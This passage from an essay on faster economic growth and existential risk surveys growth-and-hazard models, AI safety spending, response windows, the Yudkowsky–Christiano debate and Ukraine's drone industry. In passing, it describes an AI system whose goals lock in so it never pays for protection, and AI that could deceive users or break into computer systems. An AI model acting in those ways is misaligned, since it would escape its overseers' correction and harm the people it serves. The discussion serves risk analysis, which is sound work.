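| ε far above β | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

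If the risk of catastrophe stays the same every year, one will eventually happen, because the chance of getting through every year without one falls toward zero as the years add up.

In this model, ε is "far above" β when (ε − β)/β is greater than R, the long-run growth rate of output per person divided by the growth rate of the population. Catastrophe is then certain, because the danger grows faster than researchers can find new ways to reduce it. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of R between 0.5 and 2. His own exponents give (0.4 − 0.3)/0.3 = 0.33, which is below that range, so survival is possible. If β were 0.2, the result would be 1, which is within the range, so we couldn't tell whether catastrophe was certain.

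In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the yearly existential risk keeps rising for hundreds of years before it falls. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern some economists see in pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air. The chance of long-term survival in the simulation is 19.3%, and it rises to 20.8% if the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years. The faster growth raises the yearly risk for centuries, but people become rich and shift resources to safety sooner.

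The extra growth has to be permanent to improve the chance of survival. When Aschenbrenner simulated 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points, because people lived through the more dangerous boom without ending up any richer. An industrial boom that later collapsed would have the same drawback.

### The version with Trammell

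The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. An engineered virus, for example, does not become deadlier when people consume more. If he is right, a society that consumes less to protect itself may not become much safer.

Aschenbrenner had published his model as a working paper in 2020. Four years later he and the economist Philip Trammell replaced it with a different one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the hazard depend directly on the level of technology, A:

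δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with C = A x.

A is also the most that people could consume with that technology, and x is the fraction of A that they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and β is larger than both α and 1. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, x and the hazard both halve. In this model, people can therefore always reduce the hazard as technology improves, if they are willing to stop getting richer.

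A planner chooses x to get the most well-being over time, counting future years for less. While people are poor, x stays at 1 and the hazard rises at the rate αg, where g is the growth rate of technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts to hold consumption back, and the hazard eventually falls at the rate

g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

This is positive only if γ is above 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ = 0.5 and the other values from the simulation, that level is 0.5% a year, so humanity could expect to last about 200 years. A society that stopped growing at today's assumed hazard of 0.1% a year could expect to last 1,000 years. Faster growth can therefore shorten humanity's expected future when γ is low.

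In the simulation, which uses γ = 1.5, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard eventually halves with every five doublings of technology, and five doublings take about 170 years at 2% growth.

The 2019 and 2024 simulations both start from a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe today, which is a common benchmark rather than a measurement. Despite this shared starting point, they give survival chances of 19% and 65% respectively, so neither figure is a forecast.

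Stopping growth for good makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard never falls. Even continued growth can be too slow. If technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, survival is possible when

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)),

which is 5 with the simulation's values. The paper prints α − β in the denominator, but this must be a slip, since it would make the threshold negative.

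### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as a society stays in a dangerous condition. For example, every year that rival governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as the first experiment with an unfamiliar virus, and ends when the step is complete.

Speed reduces state risk because society spends less time in the dangerous condition, but it does not reduce the number of risky steps. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about the same whether scientists do them in one year or in 50.

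Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two kinds of risk by adding the speed of progress, dA/dt, to the equation:

δ = δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^ζ x^β.

If x stays constant, the risk of moving from one level of technology to the next is proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed of progress halves the risk of each step. When ζ is 1, speed does not affect this risk. When ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors have less time to check it or because several untested technologies interact.

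A hypothetical example shows how faster growth can reduce one source of risk while increasing another. A society needs 50 years at its present speed to get through a dangerous period. Each year adds 0.01 to its cumulative hazard, X, as does each of the 20 technologies it must develop. Its chance of surviving is e^(−X). If ζ is 1.5 for the new technologies, their danger grows with the square root of speed.

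| Speed | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 3 times | 17 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 10 times | 5 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 49% |
| 35 times | 1.4 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 70% |

Tripling the speed makes this society safer by removing most of the state risk, but further acceleration mainly adds transition risk. The last row is relevant to self-replicating manufacturing because going from 2% growth to a doubling every year is roughly a 35-fold acceleration.

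Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) address this trade-off in the newest version of the model, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that the business publication 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), they add that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, in which case the safest rate can be finite. 2PM concludes that risk "is outrun", but this is true only below the safest rate, and nobody knows whether a yearly doubling is below it.

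Acceleration reduces risk in more cases when a planner sets safety policy. In the 2024 model, once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, a short acceleration reduces risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. This is because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases works as well for ten laboratories as for one, so it costs less per experiment when more experiments happen at once. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

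### Jones on how much risk to accept

In the models so far, growth is a way to escape danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In the simple version of his model, a society can use AI to grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. The society can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ.

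Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, how long society should use AI depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the marginal utility of consumption falls as consumption rises.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
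|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

When γ is 1, a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is worth accepting. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling that a rich society is already close to, so even unlimited consumption would justify a single gamble only if the risk were at most one in seven.

Jones finds an important exception, which Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* also describes. If AI helped people live longer, they might reasonably accept more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Under this calculation, which leaves out people not yet born, someone who cared only about the length of their own life would take a gamble that doubled it as long as the risk of death was below 50%.

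A high γ thus supports opposite advice in the two sets of models. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it means that a richer society will protect itself, which is a reason to get rich sooner. In Jones's, it means that more wealth is hardly worth any risk, which is a reason to stop. The advice differs because stopping makes Jones's society safe, while in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models existing dangers would remain. For factories, the choice between the models depends on whether the main danger already exists or would come from the growth itself.

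*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds economic growth without AI and the option to pause AI to Jones's model. Growth without AI reduces what people gain by using AI, so they should accept less risk from it. A correction from August 2025 strengthens the case for a pause. The original code had missed some of the best solutions, and in the corrected results a pause is worthwhile in cases where it previously did not appear to be.

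### How much to spend

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development continues and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

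American officials value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. The figure is an upper limit unless the money removes the whole risk, since a programme that removed half of it would be worth only half as much.

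The full model allows for spending that only partly reduces the risk. In most cases, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people place no value on future generations, but it varies a great deal. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, from the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, reports 5.9% of GDP from Jones's results if spending can reduce the risk by a fifth rather than a half, and 29.5% if people also care about their descendants. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number.

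These figures estimate how much spending would be worthwhile and don't predict actual spending. The large gap between Jones's lowest figure and today's budgets suggests that no one is behaving like the planner in the models.

### Who would act as the planner

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, even a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year, as ordinary investors might, spends enough on safety to give humanity a good chance of survival. But this planner counts the harm to everybody and controls the whole economy. Real companies and governments compete with one another, and each would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

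A reader in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that this competition could cancel the effect of wealth. Governments buy weapons because they fear conquest, and they may keep buying them however rich their citizens become. This is a serious objection, because rising incomes everywhere do not reduce the fear of a rival who has also grown richer.

Two models examine AI races. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft) finds that competitors eventually stop racing if the race makes them rich enough, although they often take more risk than a planner would. This supports the wealth effect, but that effect helps only if the competitors survive long enough to become rich. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources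 always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer in some markets and more dangerous in others. The effect on safety reverses at a certain market size, above which firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

The planner also has to remain in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which an AI system's goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk of extinction. The system might then never pay for protection, even as wealth grew.

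### Whether safety research keeps up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Let the hazard be A × x, where A is the level of technology, and suppose that x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) because safety improves only with the passage of time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without bound and the chance of survival is zero. Their results in favour of growth require it to speed up improvements in safety as well as increases in danger.

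Safety research at an AI company may not speed up in this way. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. More computing power speeds up the development of stronger models, but safety progress depends on the share the company gives it, not on the total. Slowing development adds months of state risk and does not itself change transition risk, but it gives researchers more time to learn how to reduce both.

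In the growth models, society spends more on safety as it gets richer, but Gan finds that the company should put the most into safety early, relative to what it gives customers, because early discoveries protect every later model. In his main scenario, shifting computing from customers to safety in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

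Nobody knows how much protection such research would provide. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that keeping the hazard near 1% a month would require safety research to halve the danger of the final model almost six times. This would take at least 17 months if the company used all of its computing for it. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, but his model allows only 30 before a rival could overtake the company. Extra money would not enable the company to meet that deadline if the research itself were too slow.

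### When output doubles every year

Taken literally, the 2024 model implies that fast growth makes survival much more likely. If A doubled every year instead of growing by 2%, society would pass through each level of technology about 35 times as fast. The cumulative hazard from now on would fall from 0.43 to about 0.01, and the chance of survival would rise from 65% to about 99%.

But this result requires the planner to give up about 98% of potential consumption after ten annual doublings. Consumption would still be about 19 times as high as today, and the hazard would fall to about 0.04% a year. If people gave up nothing during those ten years, the hazard would double every year along with technology, and the chance of a catastrophe within the decade would be about 77%. At 2% growth, ten years without any response would add a risk of only about 1%. A slow response is therefore much more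 dangerous in an economy that doubles every year than in one that grows at today's pace.

The models also assume that consumption rises with productive capacity, but industrial growth would be fastest if owners reinvested everything. That would build more factories without making the public richer until the owners stopped. In the meantime, an extra dollar would matter to people as much as before, so they would lack the main reason to buy more safety. The prospect of future wealth could make survival more valuable to them, but only to a limited extent if well-being has a ceiling. If a few owners keep most of the output, everyone else may never become more willing to pay for safety.

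Building ten times as many air-filter plants does not require ten times as many dangerous experiments, so expanding production of existing goods is safer in this respect than developing new technology. More factories can also reduce state risk, the risk that accumulates while a danger lasts, if their goods end the danger. If builders installed good filters in every public building in two years instead of 20, people would spend 18 fewer years without that protection against airborne pandemics. More factories would not shorten the nuclear danger in the same way, because it lasts until governments agree to give up their weapons.

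## How faster growth shortens the time to respond

A society can be rich enough to buy protection and still act too late, because people need time to notice a danger, agree on what to do and do it. The danger may keep growing during that time.

The response window is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can stop it. Within this window, somebody has to recognise the sign and convince others that it matters. Governments or companies then have to agree on a rule or a plan and carry it out, for example by training inspectors, installing equipment or closing plants.

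### How much a danger grows during a response

If the whole response takes L years and the machines behind the danger double every T years, the number of machines grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/T).

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 2-year response | 5-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 1.04 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 16 | 1,024 |
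| A tenth of a year | 5.7 | About 1 million | Physical limits come first |

The top row is close to today's pace of growth. The other rows cover the range of estimates for automated industry, the shortest being Feynman's estimate of a tenth of a year, or a little over five weeks, for the Autofac. Suppose officials notice 1,000 unsafe factories and take two years to bring in a rule. At today's pace, the rule would apply to about 1,050 factories when it took effect. If the number of factories doubled every year, it would apply to 4,000.

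The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. In the earlier example of learning, the doubling time kept getting shorter, and the stock grew 512-fold in five and a quarter years. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would have grown only 38-fold. A delay in responding therefore lets the stock grow more when growth is accelerating.

The same reasoning gives the length of the response window. If people notice a danger when it has size m and can no longer stop it at size M, the window is

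W = T × log₂(M/m).

Productive capacity grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. The time to respond during that growth is 300 years if capacity doubles every 30 years, ten years if it doubles every year, and about one year if it doubles every five weeks.

Faster growth also makes detection harder because statistics go out of date sooner. Binder's 2026 estimates, for example, relied on tables for 2017. If output had doubled every year since then, those tables would have described an economy 1/512 the size of the one in 2026.

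### How long two treaties took

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other countries did much less. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

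Governments learned in the First World War how dangerous chemical weapons were, but the working group that prepared a complete ban did not start work until 1980. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023.

| Danger | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 11 years, 1974–1985 | 2 years, 1985–1987 | 8 years in rich countries, 1987–1996 |
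| Chemical weapons | Known since 1915 | 13 years, 1980–1993 | 30 years, 1993–2023 |

People often cite the Montreal Protocol as an unusually quick success. But if CFC production had doubled every year, it would have grown about fivefold between the discovery of the ozone hole and the signing of the treaty, and more than a thousandfold by the time rich countries stopped production.

Governments can move faster than this when they feel they must. In early 2020, many closed schools and borders within weeks of the first Covid-19 cases. Treaties may take years partly because negotiators have that long, so these two cases do not set a minimum for L. But they show that carrying out a decision can take much longer than making it. Even when governments feel more urgency, they still need to build equipment or train people.

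### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold. New weapons, attempts to seize power and disputes over the rights of AI systems could then all arrive within a few years.

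MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

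Faster growth leaves less time to respond because some things do not speed up with it, such as how fast people learn and how often institutions meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, people would make the same decisions sooner.

This comparison fits new inventions better than it fits more factories. Machines that build ten times as many air filters or houses raise few new questions for governments, but if they build ten times as many chemical plants, safety officials have ten times as many sites to inspect, even without a new invention.

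MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some preparation for these problems has to come before advanced AI, because some dangers may arrive before AI can deal with them and because treaties and human training take years. The argument for leaving the problems to AI is that safe AI can solve them, and that no other preparation will matter if the AI is unsafe. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work, such as drug discovery, where researchers gain little by searching by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

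Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. This argument applies to factories as well as to AI, since a country whose industry has already outgrown every other has less to gain from a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such an agreement binding would be very hard.

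### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

Preparation often requires research, and some research is hard to speed up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that slower economic growth would therefore improve the chance of friendly AI (FAI). Friendly AI is AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare.

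The argument depends on the difference between parallel and sequential work. Many teams can split up parallel work. In sequential work, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra people help much less. Yudkowsky thought that safe AI would need a deep theory of how a system can improve itself without changing its goals, and that this theory would take many sequential steps to develop. He thought dangerous AI would need no such theory. Developers could assemble it from many separate pieces, and it would probably benefit more from additional computing power.

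In a hypothetical race, the dangerous system takes 20 years to build with today's number of researchers, and the safety research takes 18. Teams can divide 90% of the work on the system among more people, but only half of the safety research. The example assumes that doubling the number of people halves the time needed for the work they can divide.

| Researchers on each side | Dangerous system | Safety research | Safety is |
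|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 38 years | 27 years | 11 years early |
| Same as today | 20 years | 18 years | 2 years early |
| Twice as many | 11 years | 13.5 years | 2.5 years late |
| Ten times as many | 3.8 years | 9.9 years | 6 years late |

Both projects finish sooner when they have more people, but safety no longer finishes first. Yudkowsky therefore rejected the reply that a richer society would fund more safety research, because that society would also fund more AI research in general, which would gain more from the money. He asked whether a conscientious person should avoid opportunities to speed up the world economy, but he did not recommend trying to slow it, since one person's efforts would have little effect and could be risky.

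### How sequential is safety research?

The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should help sequential work. If the population stays the same, each person in a richer economy gets more done. A researcher with better tools can finish work that would otherwise pass to a successor, who would have to learn the subject from the beginning. Grace therefore sees growth as more like slowing down time than speeding it up.

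This is a good reply if growth makes researchers more productive, but it is weaker if growth only adds factories. A robot that does the cooking and cleaning might give a researcher two more hours a day, but doubling the number of robots would not give another two. Grace recognised that the conclusion would change if growth sped up most activities but not people's ability to think and prepare. An economy with many more machines and the same human researchers fits that description. AI systems that do research could change the conclusion again, because a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person can complete ten years of sequential human thought in one year.

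Sequential steps could slow dangerous research too. In the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technological progress, 100 times as much research effort speeds up progress only about 32 times, because researchers duplicate one another's work. They also try a harsher assumption, in which people do the easily shared tasks first and eventually have to wait for experiments that must be done in order. Ten million times as much effort then speeds up progress only about 13 times. If sequential steps limit all research this severely, safety is at less of a disadvantage, and a century of progress in a decade is less certain.

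There is little direct evidence that safety research is more sequential than AI research. When a LessWrong user asked for a source in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, one reply cited Yudkowsky's post and another cited an interview in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano seemed to disagree. The answer probably varies by topic. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts, based on judgement rather than measurement, that automation will speed up most areas of AI development tenfold before it does the same for most safety research. But a commenter points out that some safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, benefits a lot from the quantity of work done.

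The cryptographer Wei Dai offered a version of the argument that does not depend on sequential research. In his example, dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year towards dangerous AI and 1 towards safe AI. Without growth, dangerous AI arrives in 100 years. It arrives in about 35 years if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, and in about six if both double every year.

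In all three cases, researchers have finished only 5% of the safety work when dangerous AI arrives. Faster growth leaves less time for something else, such as a change in public opinion or a new source of funding, to raise that share, though growth does not lower the share itself. Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to bring about such a change was growing faster than the economy.

Suppose this movement increases safety work by 30% a year, however fast the economy grows. It then finishes the 2,000 units in about 24 years, which is soon enough if the dangerous work grows by less than about 10% a year. If the dangerous work doubles every year, safety researchers finish less than 1% of their work in time. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the important question is how strongly economic growth speeds up the movement, which nobody knows how to measure.

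### Christiano's replies

In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Christiano objected that the argument needed five claims to be true:

1. The most important influence on the future is whether AI is friendly.
2. Advanced AI will come quite soon, and people are already doing the relevant work.
3. Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
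4. The main difficulty in developing that theory is the number of sequential steps.
5. A small increase in growth noticeably changes how much of the work people do in parallel.

Christiano thought each of these five had at most a 50% chance of being true, and that the chance of all five was below 1%. Even if all five were true, he expected a small increase in growth to have a tiny effect. He thought the benefit of a lower risk of war would be far larger.

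Yudkowsky answered that almost anything, including a Moon landing, can look unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. He considered the second claim irrelevant and combined the third and fourth. The probabilities he gave for the rest multiply to between about one-half and two-thirds. The two men's estimates therefore differed by at least a factor of 50, and neither man had data to settle the matter.

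Christiano's reason for dismissing the effect, that the change in growth is small, is less convincing for self-replicating manufacturing. He was discussing one extra percentage point of growth. Going from 2% growth to a doubling every year would be a much larger change.

Christiano argued that wars, accidents and the depletion of resources do not speed up in proportion to the economy. War would then be another state risk, which society reduces by getting through the dangerous period sooner. This argument supports faster growth only if the growth does not itself make war more likely.

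The cause of a slowdown matters too. Another reader noted that a cold war between China and the United States could slow economic growth while speeding up military research. Such a slowdown would not give safety researchers more time. An economy could also grow faster, by building many more houses and railways, without putting more money into dangerous technology.

A year later, Christiano (2014) took a position between the two sides in *On progress and prosperity*. He accepted that progress had greatly improved people's lives, but doubted that speeding it up would do much for the distant future. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but after that the same events would have happened 100 years sooner. People create most of the problems that could permanently change the future, so faster progress brings those problems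 forward almost as much as the means to solve them.

Asteroids and other outside threats are an exception, but in the discussion of his post, Christiano put their combined chance at less than 0.01% a year. Reaching every level of technology ten years sooner would therefore avoid a risk of less than 0.1% from them.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that the value of speeding everything up depends on how humanity ends. If an asteroid or the death of the Sun ends human history, earlier progress gives people more time at a high level of development. If human activity causes the end, earlier progress brings that forward too. Ord does not try to say which is more likely.

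### When defenders can keep up

The response formula includes only the growth of the danger, but a growing economy also makes more protective equipment. If air filters, sensors and repair machines double as quickly as the things they guard against, each factory still has as much protection as before.

Faster growth helps defenders most if they start in time. Suppose an attacker and a defender each begin with the same number of factories and can double that number every T years, but the defender starts two years later. The attacker then stays ahead by a factor of 2^(2/T) for as long as both grow at that rate. This factor is 4 if factories double every year and about a million if they double every tenth of a year.

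A larger industrial base can make up for starting late. If the rest of the world has 1,000 times as much industry as the attacker and can convert it quickly, it can start almost ten doublings late and still be ahead. That is nearly ten years with yearly doublings, but only about one year with five-week doublings. The rest of the world also has to keep growing its industry after it starts, or the attacker will overtake it.

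Defenders who rely on people are in a weaker position. If an inspector needs two years of training and the number of factories doubles every year, an agency has to start training inspectors now for four times as many sites as it inspects today. Machines could do some of the inspecting, but only if the agency trusts them. Even keeping the ratio of defenders to dangers constant does not help when the harm depends on how many dangers there are in total. If a river can absorb the waste from 10 plants but not from 20, doubling the number of inspectors along with the plants will not prevent the pollution.

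### When a small start gives warning

Exponential growth looks slow at first because it begins from a small base. Manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number would have to double 16 times to reach a billion, which would take 16 years at one doubling a year. Governments would see the robots long before then, and new factories, mines and power lines are hard to hide.

A shorter doubling time leaves much less warning. Once the Autofacs on Baffin Island reached 1% of their planned billion, they would be less than seven doublings from the target, or about eight months at five weeks per doubling. Noticing them at 0.1% instead would add only about four months.

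People may also see the growth without recognising a danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that marks the start of rapid change, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. For manufacturing, governments could choose a level of output from factories without human workers. This would shorten the decision stage, because officials would only have to check whether output had reached that level.

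Starting from a small base gives the most warning when the danger comes from a new kind of machine at a known site. There is much less warning if the danger comes from the whole economy, which is already large. If trouble began when world output reached ten times its present level, only 3.3 doublings would remain. A secret site would also give less warning, because people would not see the growth.

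### When factories leave more time than software

Software can grow much faster than factories. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect manufacturers to need years to produce millions of robots, even with a perfect design. They also estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They therefore expect rapid industrial growth to start later than rapid progress in AI and to be slower at first.

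Differences in growth rate matter a lot when a response takes two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that the computing power used to train leading AI models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, or about 20-fold in two years. With improvements in training methods included, effective computing power was growing more than tenfold a year, or over 100-fold in two years. Factories that doubled every year would grow only fourfold in the same time.

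A danger that needs a lot of equipment, such as weapons, would leave more time to respond than one that needs only software. But the extra time helps only if software does not cause a catastrophe first. AI that could break into computer systems or deceive its users could act before the robots were built.

The advantage could also shrink as factories improve. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the feedback from self-improvement may be stronger in physical industry than in software, and consider doubling times as short as a week. At that speed, productive capacity could grow more than 8,000-fold during a three-month response.

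## Weapons production and concentration of power

Factories that can make almost anything can also make weapons. If productive capacity became cheap everywhere, many more governments and armed groups could afford to attack their enemies. If a single owner held most of it, everyone else might be unable to resist that owner. Supervising factories to reduce the first danger can increase the second, because the supervisor gains a great deal of power.

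### Ukraine's drone industry

Ukraine's production of first-person-view (FPV) drones shows how quickly a country can scale up production of a cheap weapon. A pilot steers these small aircraft using live video from an onboard camera. Ukraine turned to them because it was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Denain and Rivière note that the makers started in small workshops, yet output passed two million a year. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ordinary citizens had joined in, some assembling drones in their kitchens.

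Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* prices drones at $300 to $400 each and estimates that yearly production rose from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025. That means production doubled roughly every four months. Growth slowed as the industry got bigger. Counting military drones of every kind, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) reports 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed a rate of 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Wartime officials have reasons to exaggerate, but even the lower figures show very fast growth.

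People still assemble these drones, and almost 89% of the manufacturers depend on Chinese components. Imported parts give outsiders some control over production, since China can restrict its exports. Just Security reports that supplies have been tightening since 2023. A self-replicating system with nearly full closure would remove that control, because an embargo on motors and chips would have little effect on an owner whose machines made both.

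Ukraine's experience with drones is better evidence about states than about small armed groups, because its government creates most of the demand and military spending takes up about 40% of the country's output. In *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Vernon argued that newcomers to drone warfare will probably find it harder in future. Hamas had early success against Israel in October 2023 but lacked the stockpile to defend itself afterwards. Vernon expected that if technological change slows, the advantage will go to producers with real factories, specialised components and their own AI. In that case, cheaper drones would strengthen large states more than rebels.

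### The offence-defence balance

Whether cheap weapons make attacks more successful depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use the inverse ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, their ratio is 3, and the defender must spend about 33 cents for each dollar the attacker spends.

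Ukraine's air defences show how much the defender's cost per dollar of attack can vary. In 2025 Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type attack drones, which cost up to $50,000 each. A Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security, so the defender spends at least $60 for every dollar of Shahed. A Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs about $2,500, or 5 cents per dollar of a $50,000 Shahed. If each hit takes four Stings, the defender spends 20 cents per dollar.

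The comparison leaves out radar and crews, and Patriots can also stop ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot. But Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, while Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in all of 2025. In February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region.

The main reply to the fear of cheap weapons is that cheap manufacturing makes defensive goods cheap too. If automation cut the price of Shahed attack drones and Sting interceptors by the same proportion, the defender would still spend the same number of cents for each dollar the attacker spends. This reply depends on the balance between attack and defense staying the same when both sides buy more.

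### What happens when both sides buy more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) tested that assumption with simple models of several kinds of conflict. In their model of a land invasion, the defender has to guard the whole border, while the attacker can choose where to cross.

Suppose a border has 100 crossing points, each with room for ten soldiers from either side. The defender spreads its soldiers evenly, and each defending soldier stops two attackers. The attacker fills as many points as it can. The table shows what happens when the two armies are always the same size.

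| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Growth helps the attacker at first because a larger army can exploit more thinly guarded points. Later it helps the defender, who can then guard every point well enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in attacks on software. A program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them before an attacker can use them.

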